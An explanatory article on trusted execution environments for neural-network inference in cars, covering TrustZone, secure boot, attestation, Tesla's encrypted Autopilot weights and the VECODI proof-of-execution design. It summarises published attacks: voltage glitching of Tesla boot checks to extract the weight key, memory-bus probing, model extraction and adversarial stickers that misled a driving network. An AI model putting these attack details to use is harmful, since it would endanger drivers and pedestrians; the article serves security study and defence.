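# Trusted execution environments for AI inference in vehicles: what they guarantee and what they do not

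## What a trusted execution environment is, and where it sits in a car's computers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the device, so that even the device's operating system cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. Phone makers adopted TEEs on a large scale to protect payment keys, logins and copy-protected video. Automotive suppliers and academic researchers have since applied them to vehicles, where one proposed use is to protect inference, which means running a trained neural network on an input to get an output.

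*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting this protection on a device in the field. The first is that companies regard the networks they train as valuable property, and whoever holds the device may be able to copy the network from it. The second is that the network's outputs drive decisions. In the paper's example, a vehicle brakes when an object detector identifies a pedestrian, so malware that can forge the detector's output can decide whether the vehicle brakes.

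Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car on a town street at dusk. The car's front camera captures the pedestrian, but its pedestrian detector, a neural network, reports an empty road, and the car does not brake. This failure could have many causes. Malware may have overwritten the detector's answer. Someone may have swapped the network's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it computes. A bit in memory may have flipped, or the answer may have arrived too late. Or every component may have worked as designed, and the network failed to recognise a person in a dark coat. Shielding part of a chip can help with some of these causes but not others, and which ones depends partly on where in the car the shielded part is.

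### From the camera to the brakes

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which exchange messages over an internal network. Designs divide the work differently, but a camera frame typically goes first to the driving computer, the powerful unit that handles perception. There, a direct memory access (DMA) controller, a circuit that moves data without occupying the processor's cores, writes the frame into main memory. An accelerator, a chip or part of a chip for fast parallel arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU), then reads the frame and the weights from memory and writes back a list of detected objects, which is empty in the example.

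The planner, a program on the driving computer's ordinary cores, reads the list, finds nothing in the way and maintains the car's speed. If the pedestrian had been on the list, the planner would have sent a braking command onto the internal network. A separate ECU, the gateway, filters traffic between parts of that network and passes on permitted commands. The brake ECU would then have received the command and applied the brakes.

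The gateway matters because the car's computers no longer form a closed system. Older gateways filtered messages among simple single-purpose ECUs, but a connected car adds a computer with a full operating system, several applications and links to the outside (Kayondo, You and colleagues, 2026, *SECV*). An attacker who takes over that computer can send messages that look legitimate to the gateway.

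Many of the processors in these computers already contain the hardware for a TEE, but carmakers need not use it everywhere. *Trusted Execution Environment in Automotive Critical ECUs*, from the French research institute IRT SystemX (2021), describes a reference car with TEEs in four units: the communication unit, the controller for electric charging, the central gateway and the infotainment system. The first two connect to systems outside the car, internal traffic meets at the gateway, and the infotainment system runs a very large body of code that is prone to flaws. The car's perception and decision units have no TEE, so a pedestrian detector would run without that protection.

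### How TrustZone divides a chip

Most TEE designs for cars use TrustZone, hardware from the chip designer Arm. It splits a chip into a Normal World, which runs a large operating system such as Linux and all the ordinary applications, and a Secure World, which runs a small kernel and a few trusted services, such as key management. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) justifies the split on the grounds that a small software stack offers an attacker fewer openings than a large one.

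The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must be free of exploitable faults for the guarantee to hold. It includes everything in the Secure World. *Building Trust for Smart Connected Devices*, a survey of attacks on TrustZone, points out that an attacker who can execute code there can compromise the whole system. The usual argument against moving a complete inference program into the Secure World is that a bug in the program could give an attacker that ability.

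The separation works through memory addresses. Each processor core is always in one of two states, Secure or Non-secure, and a single bit in a control register records which. With each memory access, the core also signals which of two address spaces to use. Arm suggests thinking of this signal as an extra address bit. The address 0x8000 therefore refers to two different locations, one in each space. A core in the Secure World can reach both, but a core in the Normal World can produce only Normal addresses, so Linux, which runs there, cannot refer to the Secure location.

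The processor core only labels each access as Secure or Normal, and the hardware connecting it to memory and devices blocks accesses that aren't allowed. The TrustZone Address Space Controller divides main memory into Secure and Normal regions (one Arm product supports up to nine), and only Secure software can set the boundaries. The TrustZone Protection Controller does the same for peripherals, so a designer can reserve a network interface for the Secure World.

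Accelerators complicate this because devices such as GPUs and DMA controllers access memory directly, and many of them do not distinguish between the two worlds. Arm lists three remedies. The chip designer can wire the device permanently to one world, Secure software can assign it to one world at boot, or a separate memory management unit in front of the device can choose the world for each page. With either of the first two, the device can reach only one address space. If a carmaker puts the detector's weights in Secure memory, an accelerator that reaches only Normal memory cannot read them. An accelerator that reaches only Secure memory can, but then the camera frame must also be in Secure memory, and the DMA controller that delivers it needs access to Secure memory too.

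The protected memory on the chip is also far too small to hold the weights of any but the simplest detector. Arm describes it as typically a couple of hundred kilobytes. The weights have to go into separate memory chips, which Arm calls less secure because an attacker can more easily read or modify them. The address controller does not protect against a probe on the wires outside the chip, because it only checks requests that come from inside it.

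### Crossing between the worlds

Software in the Normal World cannot jump into Secure code at will. Suppose the program that runs the detector needs a trusted service, say the decryption of the weights. The steps are these:

1. The program calls a library, which places a request in a queue in memory, and a driver in the Normal World's kernel takes over.
2. The driver executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call. The core jumps to the secure monitor, a small piece of software at the processor's highest privilege level.
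3. The monitor saves the contents of the core's registers, since most registers exist in one copy that both worlds share. It changes the state bit and loads the Secure World's own register contents.
4. The core continues in the Secure kernel, which reads the request and starts the service. The way back also leads through the monitor.

The request queue must be in Normal memory so that both worlds can access it, but any software that controls the Normal World can rewrite the queue. Arm therefore tells developers to assume that any request or data from the Normal World may be malicious. For example, if Linux passes camera frames to a detector in the Secure World, a compromised Linux can substitute an old frame of an empty street. The detector will process that frame correctly and report that the road is empty, even if it no longer is.

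### Secure boot, sealed storage and remote attestation

Isolation offers little protection if an attacker can replace the Secure software before the car starts. Secure boot addresses this with a chain of checks. The first code to run comes from read-only memory on the chip. This code is the root of trust, which everyone has to trust unchecked because nothing runs before it. It verifies the second stage of the boot software before loading it. The second stage sets up main memory, then verifies and loads the Secure kernel and the Normal World's firmware. The checks use digital signatures. To save space, the chip permanently stores only a hash (a short fingerprint) of the manufacturer's public key, which is enough to detect a substitute key. A counter that can only go up records the firmware version, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability. These checks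 happen at start-up, so a program that passes them may still contain a bug that an attacker exploits later.

Sealed storage is encryption under a key that only trusted code on one particular chip can use. The factory writes a different random key into each chip's permanent memory, so breaking into one chip does not open all the others. In Arm's example, Secure software uses this device key to protect a second key, which encrypts the files in ordinary flash storage. The same arrangement would suit a file of model weights. Someone who copies the flash gets only encrypted data. Malware can still damage data it cannot read. Arm notes that software might corrupt the stored key, and counts this as a loss of integrity that exposes no data.

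Remote attestation lets a device prove to an outsider which software it has loaded. The root of trust hashes the software and signs the hash with a key specific to the device. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with a known good value. The verifier might be a carmaker's server or another computer in the same vehicle. In the design by Kayondo and colleagues, the gateway checks the connected computer. Kiri and colleagues stress that the signed statement covers what software the device holds and does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. Their own system aims to provide a stronger property, proof of execution, which ties a given output to a completed run of a named function.

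### Enclaves, shielded virtual machines and security modules

Other hardware isolates different parts of the system. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) shield a region inside a single application, called an enclave, from the operating system, and the processor encrypts the enclave's memory. *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX* (Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues, 2025) reports that entering or leaving an enclave takes up to 14,000 processor cycles. Earlier versions of SGX typically offered 128 or 256 mebibytes of enclave memory; newer ones offer up to a tebibyte, with weaker integrity protection. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture shield an entire virtual machine. Developers can then run existing software almost unchanged, but the guest operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base. A hardware security module (HSM) is a small, separate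 processor that stores keys and performs cryptography. *Trusted Execution Environments in Automotive Real-Time Systems* (Manthe, 2025) describes three classes of automotive HSM, of which only the most capable has hardware for the public-key methods behind digital signatures. The paper also notes that an HSM is generally much slower than the main cores. It can check the signature on a file of weights or a braking command, but it is unsuited to running a detector on a stream of camera frames.

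### The claims a TEE may support

"The inference runs in a TEE" can mean several things, and a product or research design may deliver one without the others. Applied to the frame with the pedestrian, the claims are:

1. The model stays secret. Nobody who controls the Normal World can read the detector's weights, either in storage or while the network runs.
2. The model is unaltered. The weights that processed the frame are the ones the carmaker approved.
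3. This code is loaded. The driving computer holds the approved detector program, and a verifier can confirm it.
4. This output came from this run. The empty list is what the approved program, with the approved weights, computed from that frame, and no one substituted another list.

Either of the first two is possible without the other. A carmaker could sign its weights to protect their integrity but publish them openly, or encrypt them to keep them secret but omit the integrity check, so that an attacker could still damage the file. Kiri and colleagues describe another threat to secrecy, called model extraction, in which an attacker without access to the weights sends the network many carefully chosen inputs and builds a copy from its outputs. Isolation alone does not stop this, so their design also limits how many times anyone may run the model.

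Many TEEs do not guarantee availability, meaning that the computation will run when the car needs it. In a typical TrustZone system, the Normal World's operating system decides when the Secure World gets processor time. Arm says this design "can ensure confidentiality but not availability", though giving Secure interrupts priority can improve availability. Yuhala and colleagues argue that SGX and TDX cannot, in theory, provide strict real-time guarantees, because the operating system or hypervisor may be hostile and enclaves also depend on it for the time of day. They assume an attacker who wants to read data but not interrupt the service. That assumption fits a cloud company under contract, but it excludes malware designed to stop a car from braking.

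### Which attackers count

A threat model sets out what an attacker is assumed to be able to do and which attacks are excluded. TEEs do not all share one threat model, but the published ones have much in common. A presentation from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, summarises its requirements for TEEs and divides an attack into two phases. While looking for a weakness, the attacker may use any equipment and may destroy devices. When exploiting the weakness, the attacker can only run malicious software, either remotely or with basic access to the device, and does not damage it. This division suits cars because an attacker can buy one, take it apart and use the findings against thousands of others.

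The threat models differ on physical attacks. Kiri and colleagues include an attacker who copies the contents of the flash memory. They exclude fault injection (deliberately causing errors in a chip, for instance by disturbing its supply voltage) and side channels (inferring secrets from traces such as timing or power use). Kayondo and colleagues also exclude both. Yuhala and colleagues, writing about servers, include an attacker who listens in on the wires to memory but assume that nobody opens the processor's package.

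| Attacker | What the attacker might do | Within a standard TEE threat model? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote malware | Enters over a wireless link and tries to overwrite the detector's output | Yes |
| Compromised operating system | Reads and changes anything in the Normal World, including the frame in memory, and decides when the Secure World runs | Yes for secrecy and integrity of what is inside the TEE; usually no for availability |
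| Malicious app | Sends false requests to the Secure World, or vehicle commands in another app's name | Yes |
| Owner with tools | Copies the flash, probes the memory wires or disturbs the supply voltage | In part: Kiri and colleagues include copying the flash, Yuhala and colleagues include probing the wires; voltage attacks are usually out |
| Thief of the chip | Takes the processor to a laboratory and opens it to extract keys | Usually no |
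| Someone who alters the scene | Changes what the camera sees, for example with a sticker on a road sign | No; this attacker touches nothing inside the car |

A car's owner is in a different position from a phone's owner. The car's owner has physical access to it for years, may want to unlock a paid feature or inspect the software, and has ample opportunity to connect equipment. A company that wants to keep its model weights secret therefore has to count the owner among the attackers.

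### Security and functional safety

Security means resisting people who intend harm. Functional safety, a separate engineering discipline with its own standards, means avoiding harm from unintended faults, such as a loose connector, a worn part, a flipped bit in memory or a programming error. The two depend on each other in a car, since an intruder who can reach the brakes endangers lives, but they can also conflict. Under secure boot, for example, a device usually does not start if its second boot stage fails its check, according to Arm's guide. That is an inconvenience on a phone, but if a car's driving computer restarts on a motorway, engineers also need to have decided what steers and brakes in the meantime.

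A TEE can also serve safety. IRT SystemX lists a recovery system in the Secure World as one possible TEE service, which would provide a fail-safe mode when the main operating system stops responding. That helps when a computer has crashed. The detector at dusk may be a harder case because its list of objects is empty even though there is no intruder, no part has failed, and the program finishes on time.

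## Tesla's Autopilot computer: encrypted model weights and a voltage attack

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, runs on a computer that the company has redesigned several times. Hardware 4, the 2023 version, keeps its neural network weights encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. Because this computer is in production cars, it gives a good idea of what a carmaker chooses to protect and how well that protection withstands a physical attack.

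The detailed public account of Hardware 4 is *Glitching AP4*, a set of slides by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, who broke into the computer and reverse-engineered its design from the finished hardware and software. Three of the four speakers worked at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). Some of the diagrams in the slides allow more than one reading.

Tesla's own descriptions are much less detailed, and they concern the previous generation, Hardware 3. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self-driving chip is six times more powerful* (2019) reports from a company presentation that a security chip lets the system run only code that Tesla has signed. Slides for chip designers by Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, who built the Hardware 3 chip at Tesla, show a block labelled "Safety & Security" without explaining it. The account of the weight encryption below therefore relies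 on reverse engineering, without confirmation from Tesla.

### The chips and their boot checks

The Hardware 4 board carries two copies of a chip called Turbo Neo, each with its own memory and storage. A Turbo Neo contains twenty ordinary Arm cores that run Linux, along with two graphics processors and a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural networks. It also contains three small co-processors, labeled in the slides as SSS, which handles security; SGK, which handles safety; and VEH.

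The second chip is there for functional safety. Tesla said that each of Hardware 3's two chips computes a driving plan and that the car acts if the plans agree. According to WikiChip, a separate safety processor compares them. A faulty part in one chip should make the plans differ. But if both chips run the same network on the dusk frame with the pedestrian, both will fail to detect the pedestrian and the plans will agree.

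A Turbo Neo starts in its security co-processor. Code in read-only memory loads Tesla's root certificate from a flash chip on the board and compares it with a hash stored permanently in the processor. This code and the stored hash are the root of trust. The public key in the root certificate verifies a second certificate, whose key verifies a third, and Tesla signs its firmware with the private key that matches the third. The co-processor uses this chain to check its own first boot loader. Later stages then check the software for the safety co-processor, VEH and the main cores before any of it runs.

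### How the weights reach the NPU

The networks arrive over the internet, and Linux on the main cores downloads them. Tesla evidently did not want Linux to be able to read them. On the researchers' reading, the weights take this route:

1. Linux asks Tesla's servers for the weights and receives an encrypted file. It also asks for the weight encryption key, which opens the file.
2. The server sends that key wrapped, which means encrypted so that only this particular computer can open it. Tesla signs the message.
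3. The safety co-processor checks the signature against a Tesla public key in its firmware and unwraps the weight key.
4. The co-processor encrypts the weight key again, this time under a key that belongs to the chip, and adds a code that reveals tampering. The result goes into flash storage.
5. When the car needs the network, the encrypted weights go into a secure memory that belongs to the NPU. The co-processor recovers the weight key with the chip key, and decryption takes place in the secure memory. The decrypted weights never leave it.

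The wrapping in step 2 uses a standard method, the Elliptic Curve Integrated Encryption Scheme. Let *G* be a publicly known point on an elliptic curve. The car's computer has a secret number *d* and a public key *P* = *dG*. For each message, the server picks a fresh random number *e* and includes the point *E* = *eG*. The server can compute *eP* and the car can compute *dE*. Both equal *deG*, so the two sides share a secret that neither has transmitted. An eavesdropper sees only *P* and *E*, and there is no known practical way to compute *deG* from them. Both sides hash the shared point to derive symmetric keys. The server uses one key to encrypt the weight key and another to produce a tag, which the car checks to detect any change to the message.

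Like other sealed storage, this arrangement works well against someone who copies the flash, because the chip key stays in the processor.

### In what sense this is a trusted execution environment

Tesla's design counts as a TEE because the part of inference that handles the weights runs where the main operating system cannot reach it. The isolation comes from separate co-processors and reserved memory, rather than from a second world on the main cores as in TrustZone. The slides do not call the design a TEE or mention TrustZone.

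Tesla's design mainly protects the secrecy of the model. The signature and the tamper-detection code cover the weight key, but the slides show no comparable check on the weight file, though one may exist. The computer identifies itself to Tesla's servers with its own board key. This proves which board is connecting but, unlike remote attestation, doesn't prove what software the board is running. The slides also show no mechanism that ties an output to a particular run of the network.

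Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes what researchers could do on Hardware 2.5, an older Tesla computer, after gaining full control of Linux. They could replace the camera image just before it entered the neural network and read the result as it came out. They could also change steering commands on their way to the car's internal network. If Hardware 4 passes frames and results through Linux in a similar way, malware in control of Linux could hide a pedestrian from Autopilot without reading the weights.

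### The voltage attack

A processor computes correctly only within a certain supply voltage range. If the voltage drops briefly, a bit may flip or the processor may skip an instruction. Voltage fault injection, or glitching, exploits this. Such faults could also alter a network's weights, but Kühnapfel and colleagues targeted the boot checks. Every such check contains an instruction that branches to either acceptance or rejection, and a fault at that moment can make the processor take the wrong branch.

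In their attack, the read-only code accepted a root certificate that was not Tesla's. The researchers counted 292 successes and no false positives in 60,083 attempts, made at about 33 a second over roughly half an hour. Fewer than one attempt in 200 worked, but a failure sets the attacker back very little because the chip resets and the equipment tries again. At that rate, the attack succeeds about once every six seconds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within half a minute is about 99 per cent.

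The team measured the rate on one chip, and another might behave differently. The figure also excludes preparation, which can take far longer than the attack itself for a first attack on a new board.

The slides also list which secrets an attacker could then extract:

| Secret | What it is for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies this computer to Tesla's servers | Extractable |
| Weight encryption key | Decrypts the networks' weights | Extractable |
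| Flash memory protector key | Encrypts the computer's main storage | Marked with a question mark |
| Chip root key | Permanent secret of the chip | Seems safe |
| Chip AES/HMAC key | Chip-level encryption and authentication, including the wrapping of the stored weight key | Seems safe |

An attacker can extract the weight key but not the chip key that wraps it, because the processor stores them differently. The chip key goes straight into a key slot, where the cryptographic hardware can use it but software cannot read it. Once unwrapped, the weight key sits in the safety co-processor's working memory, which software on that co-processor can read. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using key slots wherever possible. A slot for the weight key might have kept it on the chip even after the boot checks had failed.

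### Why the first check matters most

Once the read-only code has accepted an attacker's certificate, all the later checks can work as designed and still approve the attacker's software, because the attacker has signed it. The rule that only the safety co-processor may unwrap the weight key also still holds, but the attacker can now choose which program that co-processor runs, including one that copies the key out.

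Attestation has the same dependency, because a verifier that receives a correctly signed hash has to assume that genuine code computed it. An attacker who controls the hashing code can report the approved software's hash while running other software, and one who has copied the signing key can sign a false report without the original device. Claims about which software is loaded, or which model produced an output, can therefore be no more reliable than the device's security in the first few milliseconds after power-on.

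This is difficult to repair because the faulty check is in the chip's read-only memory, which the software updates Tesla sends to its cars cannot change.

### The same weakness in earlier car computers

Nearly the same attack had already broken Hardware 3 in 2023. The abstract of the Chaos Computer Club talk *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) describes gaining full control of the system and extracting the key that identifies the computer to Tesla. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that three doctoral students bought the board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools. Keysight, which sells security testing, reports in *Hacking Tesla with Fault Injection* (2024) that the team spent several months tuning its setup.

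They then started a recovery version of Linux, which let them log in and copy proprietary software and user data, including fragments of driving video. They could not read some of the stored data because it was encrypted. Keysight called the method the most basic form of fault injection and found it surprising that the chip had no protection against it. Keysight has an interest in drawing this conclusion, but the result supports it.

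Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new defences in Hardware 4. Hardware 4 was already in cars in 2023, and chip designs are fixed long before that stage, so the lack of new defences does not show that Tesla ignored the warning from that year's talk. But Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues had published an earlier warning in 2021. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes how they broke the root of trust of Nvidia's Tegra X2, a chip in Tesla's earlier Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems, using a development module rather than a car. A voltage fault re-enabled a hidden loading program that Nvidia uses for factory tests, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges and extract the keys for later boot stages. Once they had found the right settings, the attack usually took less than two seconds.

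Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed the result. The company also said that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, which Bittner and colleagues report but did not test. Such countermeasures exist because smartcard makers have dealt with voltage faults since about 2000. A chip can shut down when it detects a sudden drop in its supply voltage, and software can perform an important check twice so that one fault is not enough to bypass it. For boards already in use, Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive parts with metal shields and hard resin. Bittner and colleagues expect each of these measures to make an attack harder but not impossible. For example, a determined attacker can move a resin-covered chip to their own board.

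Other physical attacks listen in on, or tamper with, the wires between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers published three of these in 2025. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory. The latest, TEE.fail, works on DDR5, the type in recent servers, and needs a device between the processor and the memory, SecurityWeek reports. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and with stolen attestation keys the researchers could run AI programs without any protection while appearing to run them inside Nvidia's protected environment. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment below $1,000, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. All three attacks were demonstrated on server hardware, and none was shown to affect a vehicle chip. Tesla's boards use different memory, LPDDR4 on Hardware 3 and GDDR6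 on Hardware 4, so the published devices would not carry over directly. Whether a similar attack could read Tesla's weights depends on where the NPU's "secure memory" is. If it is on the same chip as the NPU, a probe on the board's wires cannot reach it. If it is a reserved region of the GDDR6 chips, the decrypted weights travel over those wires, and their secrecy depends on whether anything encrypts the traffic.

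### The owner as attacker

In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) consider an insider who already has the keys and wants the car to do something its maker does not allow. Most discussions of car hacking instead assume an outsider who wants to get into somebody else's car. The researchers demonstrated a voltage attack on the AMD processor in Tesla's infotainment system, aiming to unlock the heated rear seats, which Tesla had installed but locked in software.

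That attack also compromised a TEE, the AMD chip's security processor, which runs its own small operating system. The researchers extracted from it the credentials a car uses with Tesla's servers and the key to the owner's stored data. Tesla had meanwhile changed the seat heaters so that only a signed setting could switch them on, which shows that a carmaker can protect individual features even when the underlying chip stays vulnerable.

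There is good evidence that ordinary owners will go to some trouble to unlock Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In April 2026 Electrek described a cottage industry of devices that owners connect to the car's internal network for this purpose, especially in Europe, where regulators had not yet approved the software. Carscoops reports that one such device sells for $550, that Tesla has disabled driver-assistance functions in cars where it detects them, and that users in South Korea could face up to two years in prison. The devices send messages on the network and do not break into the Autopilot chip, so they are weak evidence of how many owners would attempt a voltage attack, but they do show that some owners would buy a finished product.

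Voltage attacks can also be packaged as a product. Bittner and colleagues point out that a small implant could repeat the fault at every start, and that a group called Team Xecuter had already made one for the Nintendo Switch. One skilled team does the difficult work, and customers only have to install the implant. A company that wants a competitor's weights can carry out the attack itself, on a car it buys or a board from a scrapyard.

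### One car or the whole fleet

A carmaker can argue, largely correctly, that an attack with a soldering iron on one car is not an attack on a fleet. Anyone who has hours alone with another person's car also has simpler ways to make it crash. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* relays *Der Spiegel*'s assessment that the 2023 attack was not feasible outside a laboratory on other people's parked cars, and reports that Tesla had not issued a statement. The key that identifies each computer is unique and cannot unlock another. The effect of a fault also ends with a restart, unless the attacker leaves an implant behind. Tesla told Werling and colleagues that it was "relieved" about this in the case of the infotainment attack.

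The reply works for secrets that differ from car to car, but less well for software and neural networks, which are generally the same in cars with the same computer.

Someone who has copied the software from one car can search it for programming errors and then exploit them remotely in other cars. Tencent Keen Security Lab has already broken into a Tesla driving computer remotely, using mobile data and Wi-Fi on the older hardware, and then steered a car with a wireless game controller. Tesla replied, in a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab (2019) published with its findings, that it had fixed the main vulnerability in updates before the group reported the research and had never seen a customer affected. This is a fair answer for software, because the maker can repair an error once it knows about it.

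A competitor who wants the model weights, by contrast, needs only the first of the two attack phases that Common Criteria distinguishes, the search for a weakness. One success on one chip is enough, however many other cars remain secure. The slides list the weight key as extractable. They do not report that anyone has published Tesla's weights, but someone with the key and a matching encrypted file can decrypt the file on any computer.

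Stolen weights could also help someone fool the cars. The Keen Lab researchers used a single compromised car to develop adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network misreads them. A picture on a screen in front of the windscreen switched on the wipers in dry weather, and small stickers at a junction led a self-steering car into the oncoming lane. Neither attack requires access to the target car. Tesla objected that drivers can override the system at any time and should be prepared to, but this does not address the network's error.

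Keen Lab did this without usable weights by treating the network as a black box, putting in images and reading off the results. Each trial on the car took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need very large numbers of trials to estimate how the output responds to each pixel. An attacker who has the weights can calculate that response directly on their own machines, without a car. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes such attacks slower and harder, but Keen Lab's results show that it does not prevent them.

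Tesla also can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. It can train new networks and send them out encrypted under a new key, after which the stolen weights no longer match those in its cars. This may not help much, because an adversarial example made for one network often works against another that does the same job.

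## VECODI: proving that a given model produced a given output

VECODI, the research design by Kiri and colleagues, attaches a signed token to each output. Anyone who checks the token can confirm which program and which model computed that output. The design also keeps the model secret and limits how often anyone can run it. Tesla's computer keeps its weights encrypted, but the slides on Hardware 4 don't describe a way to link a particular output to a particular network. VECODI is built for microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers found in sensors, which are far less powerful than Tesla's hardware.

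### What attestation leaves open

Remote attestation proves which software a device holds. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is weak evidence about the device's results. A device can hold the approved program and never run it. Malware can run a different program and put the approved one back before the next check. Even after a correct run, malware can overwrite the output, which attestation does not cover.

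Every attestation would still succeed if, for example, malware in a camera module left the pedestrian detector unchanged in memory but never started it, and sent the planner an empty list of detections for every frame.

An older system called SMART checked a program and then jumped straight to its first instruction. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that this guarantees only that the program starts. Malware could interrupt it and never let it finish, or a DMA transfer could change its output while it ran. In their design, the device runs the program first, then attests the program and its output together. Extra hardware on the chip detects any change to either in between.

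### How a proof of execution works

The protocol has two parties, a device and a verifier. In a car, the verifier could be the driving computer, which has to decide whether to accept a camera module's output.

1. Request. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a value it has not used before, and names the function it wants the device to run.
2. Monitored run. The device's root of trust starts the function at its first instruction and monitors it. If other software interferes, there will be no proof.
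3. Signed token. If the function reaches its end, the root of trust signs a token that covers the challenge, the function's code, its input and its output.
4. Check. The verifier checks the signature and compares each part of the token with what it expected.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues define security for this protocol as a game. The attacker controls all the software on the device and can change any memory that hardware does not protect. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts a proof although the function did not run in full between the request and the reply, or accepts an output that the run did not produce. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. The definition does not require the function to be correct, so a program with errors can still have a valid proof.

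VECODI's token has the form

*T* = Sign(*sk*, *F* ‖ *u* ‖ *M* ‖ *In* ‖ *Out* ‖ *pk*)

where *sk* is a signing key that only the device's Secure World can use, and ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end. The other symbols are the things the token binds together:

| Part | Meaning | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | A request number that only goes up, which serves as the challenge | Replaying an old answer |
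| *F* | The program's code, including the part that reads the camera | Running other code, or feeding in a substitute image |
| *M* | The model's identifier | Using another network |
| *In* | Public settings, such as how to prepare the image | Changing the settings |
| *Out* | The output | Changing the answer afterwards |
| *pk* | The model provider's public key | Passing off another company's model |

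Kiri and colleagues left the camera frame out of the token so that a verifier can check a result without seeing a private image. The token still covers the source of the image indirectly, because the program *F* contains the camera driver and starts the network as soon as it has read the frame. Proof that *F* ran is therefore also proof that the frame came through the camera's interface.

### A third environment between the two worlds

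Placing *F* in the Secure World would take up scarce Secure memory and enlarge the trusted computing base. Kiri and colleagues also point out that the Normal World usually manages any accelerator on the chip, so Secure code could not easily use it.

They add a third environment instead, which they call SHANGRI-LA. Its code occupies Normal World memory and runs in the processor's Non-secure state, so it cannot reach anything in the Secure World. Other Normal World software, in turn, cannot alter its code or read its private data. This works because Secure software on these chips can change, while the device is running, which memory counts as Secure. One inference goes as follows:

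1. At the factory, the model's provider stores a hash of the program and model in the Secure World, along with the key that decrypts the weights. The encrypted weights go into ordinary flash memory.
2. At the start of a session, Secure software checks the program against the hash, marks its memory as Secure and decrypts the weights there. Normal World software can no longer access that memory.
3. When a signed request arrives, Secure software checks it, switches off interrupts, marks the memory as Non-secure and starts the program.
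4. The program reads the camera, runs the network and hands control back. Secure software erases the program's working memory, marks the rest as Secure again, updates the request number and switches interrupts back on.
5. If the request asked for a proof, Secure software signs the token.

During step 4, the decrypted weights are in memory that Normal World software could read if it were running. It can't run, because the chip has only one core and nothing can interrupt the program. DMA is harder to rule out, since a transfer that malware set up beforehand doesn't need the core. Kiri and colleagues assume a controller that can restrict such transfers by memory region. They explain how this protects the memory while it is marked Secure, but not how it does so during the run.

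With interrupts switched off, the microcontroller also cannot respond to anything else until the network has finished. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, address this problem on the same model of microcontroller. Their system lets other tasks interrupt the program, blocks or records interference with its data, and logs where each interruption happened and how long it lasted. The verifier can then reject a run with a suspicious delay. In tests, programs took 10.6 to 19.8 per cent longer with a single task, and up to 26.8 per cent longer with eight competing tasks. However, the system does not try to keep data secret. If VECODI simply allowed interrupts, any software that ran during one could read the decrypted weights.

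### Model extraction and the query limit

Encryption does not prevent model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers to chosen inputs. If a very simple model outputs a weighted sum of *n* numbers plus a constant, *n* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for the *n* weights and the constant. A deep network can't be solved this way, but an attacker can train a second network on the recorded inputs and outputs until it gives much the same answers, and more queries generally make the copy more accurate.

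The provider sets VECODI's query limit by signing an authorisation that names one user and a maximum number of runs, both of which the Secure World stores. Each request from that user carries a number and a signature, and the device rejects the request if it has already passed that number or if the number exceeds the maximum. The provider can raise or lower the maximum later with another signed message.

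Kiri and colleagues let the provider choose the maximum and do not measure how much a given limit degrades a stolen copy. In a car, the limit would have to be very high. A detector that processes 30 frames a second runs 108,000 times an hour, so a limit high enough for even a few weeks of normal driving also gives an owner millions of queries. A low limit would also block explanation methods that run a model many times on altered inputs. The direct connection to the camera may be the greater obstacle for an attacker, since software on the device cannot submit image files to the network. But an owner can put a screen in front of the lens and record the network's outputs.

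### Results on a development board

Kiri and colleagues built VECODI on a development board with an Arm Cortex-M33 microcontroller. The board has one core running at 110 megahertz, 512 kilobytes of flash and 256 kilobytes of working memory, 64 of them assigned to the Secure World. The network was a 76.375-kilobyte version of ResNet, a common image classifier. They treated its last three layers, about half of the total, as secret and left the rest unencrypted.

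An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds on average over 100 runs, compared with 1,160.93 without the third environment, a difference of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent. That is the time isolation adds, and it excludes signing the token, which takes another 230.38 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues leave out the signing time because the design they compare against also has to sign its outputs. Compared with a detector that signs nothing, the added time would be about 231 milliseconds, or 20 per cent, and a complete inference with proof would take about 1.39 seconds.

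Faster signatures based on symmetric cryptography would help, but the verifier would then need the same secret key as the device, so a dishonest verifier could forge tokens.

Setting up the environment took 77 milliseconds and changing the authorisation took 457 milliseconds, but a device would do both once per session, not for every image. The timing test used images stored in flash memory. In a separate case study, the board received images from a camera over a serial connection, and ten inferences took 1,428.42 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,427.57 milliseconds without VECODI.

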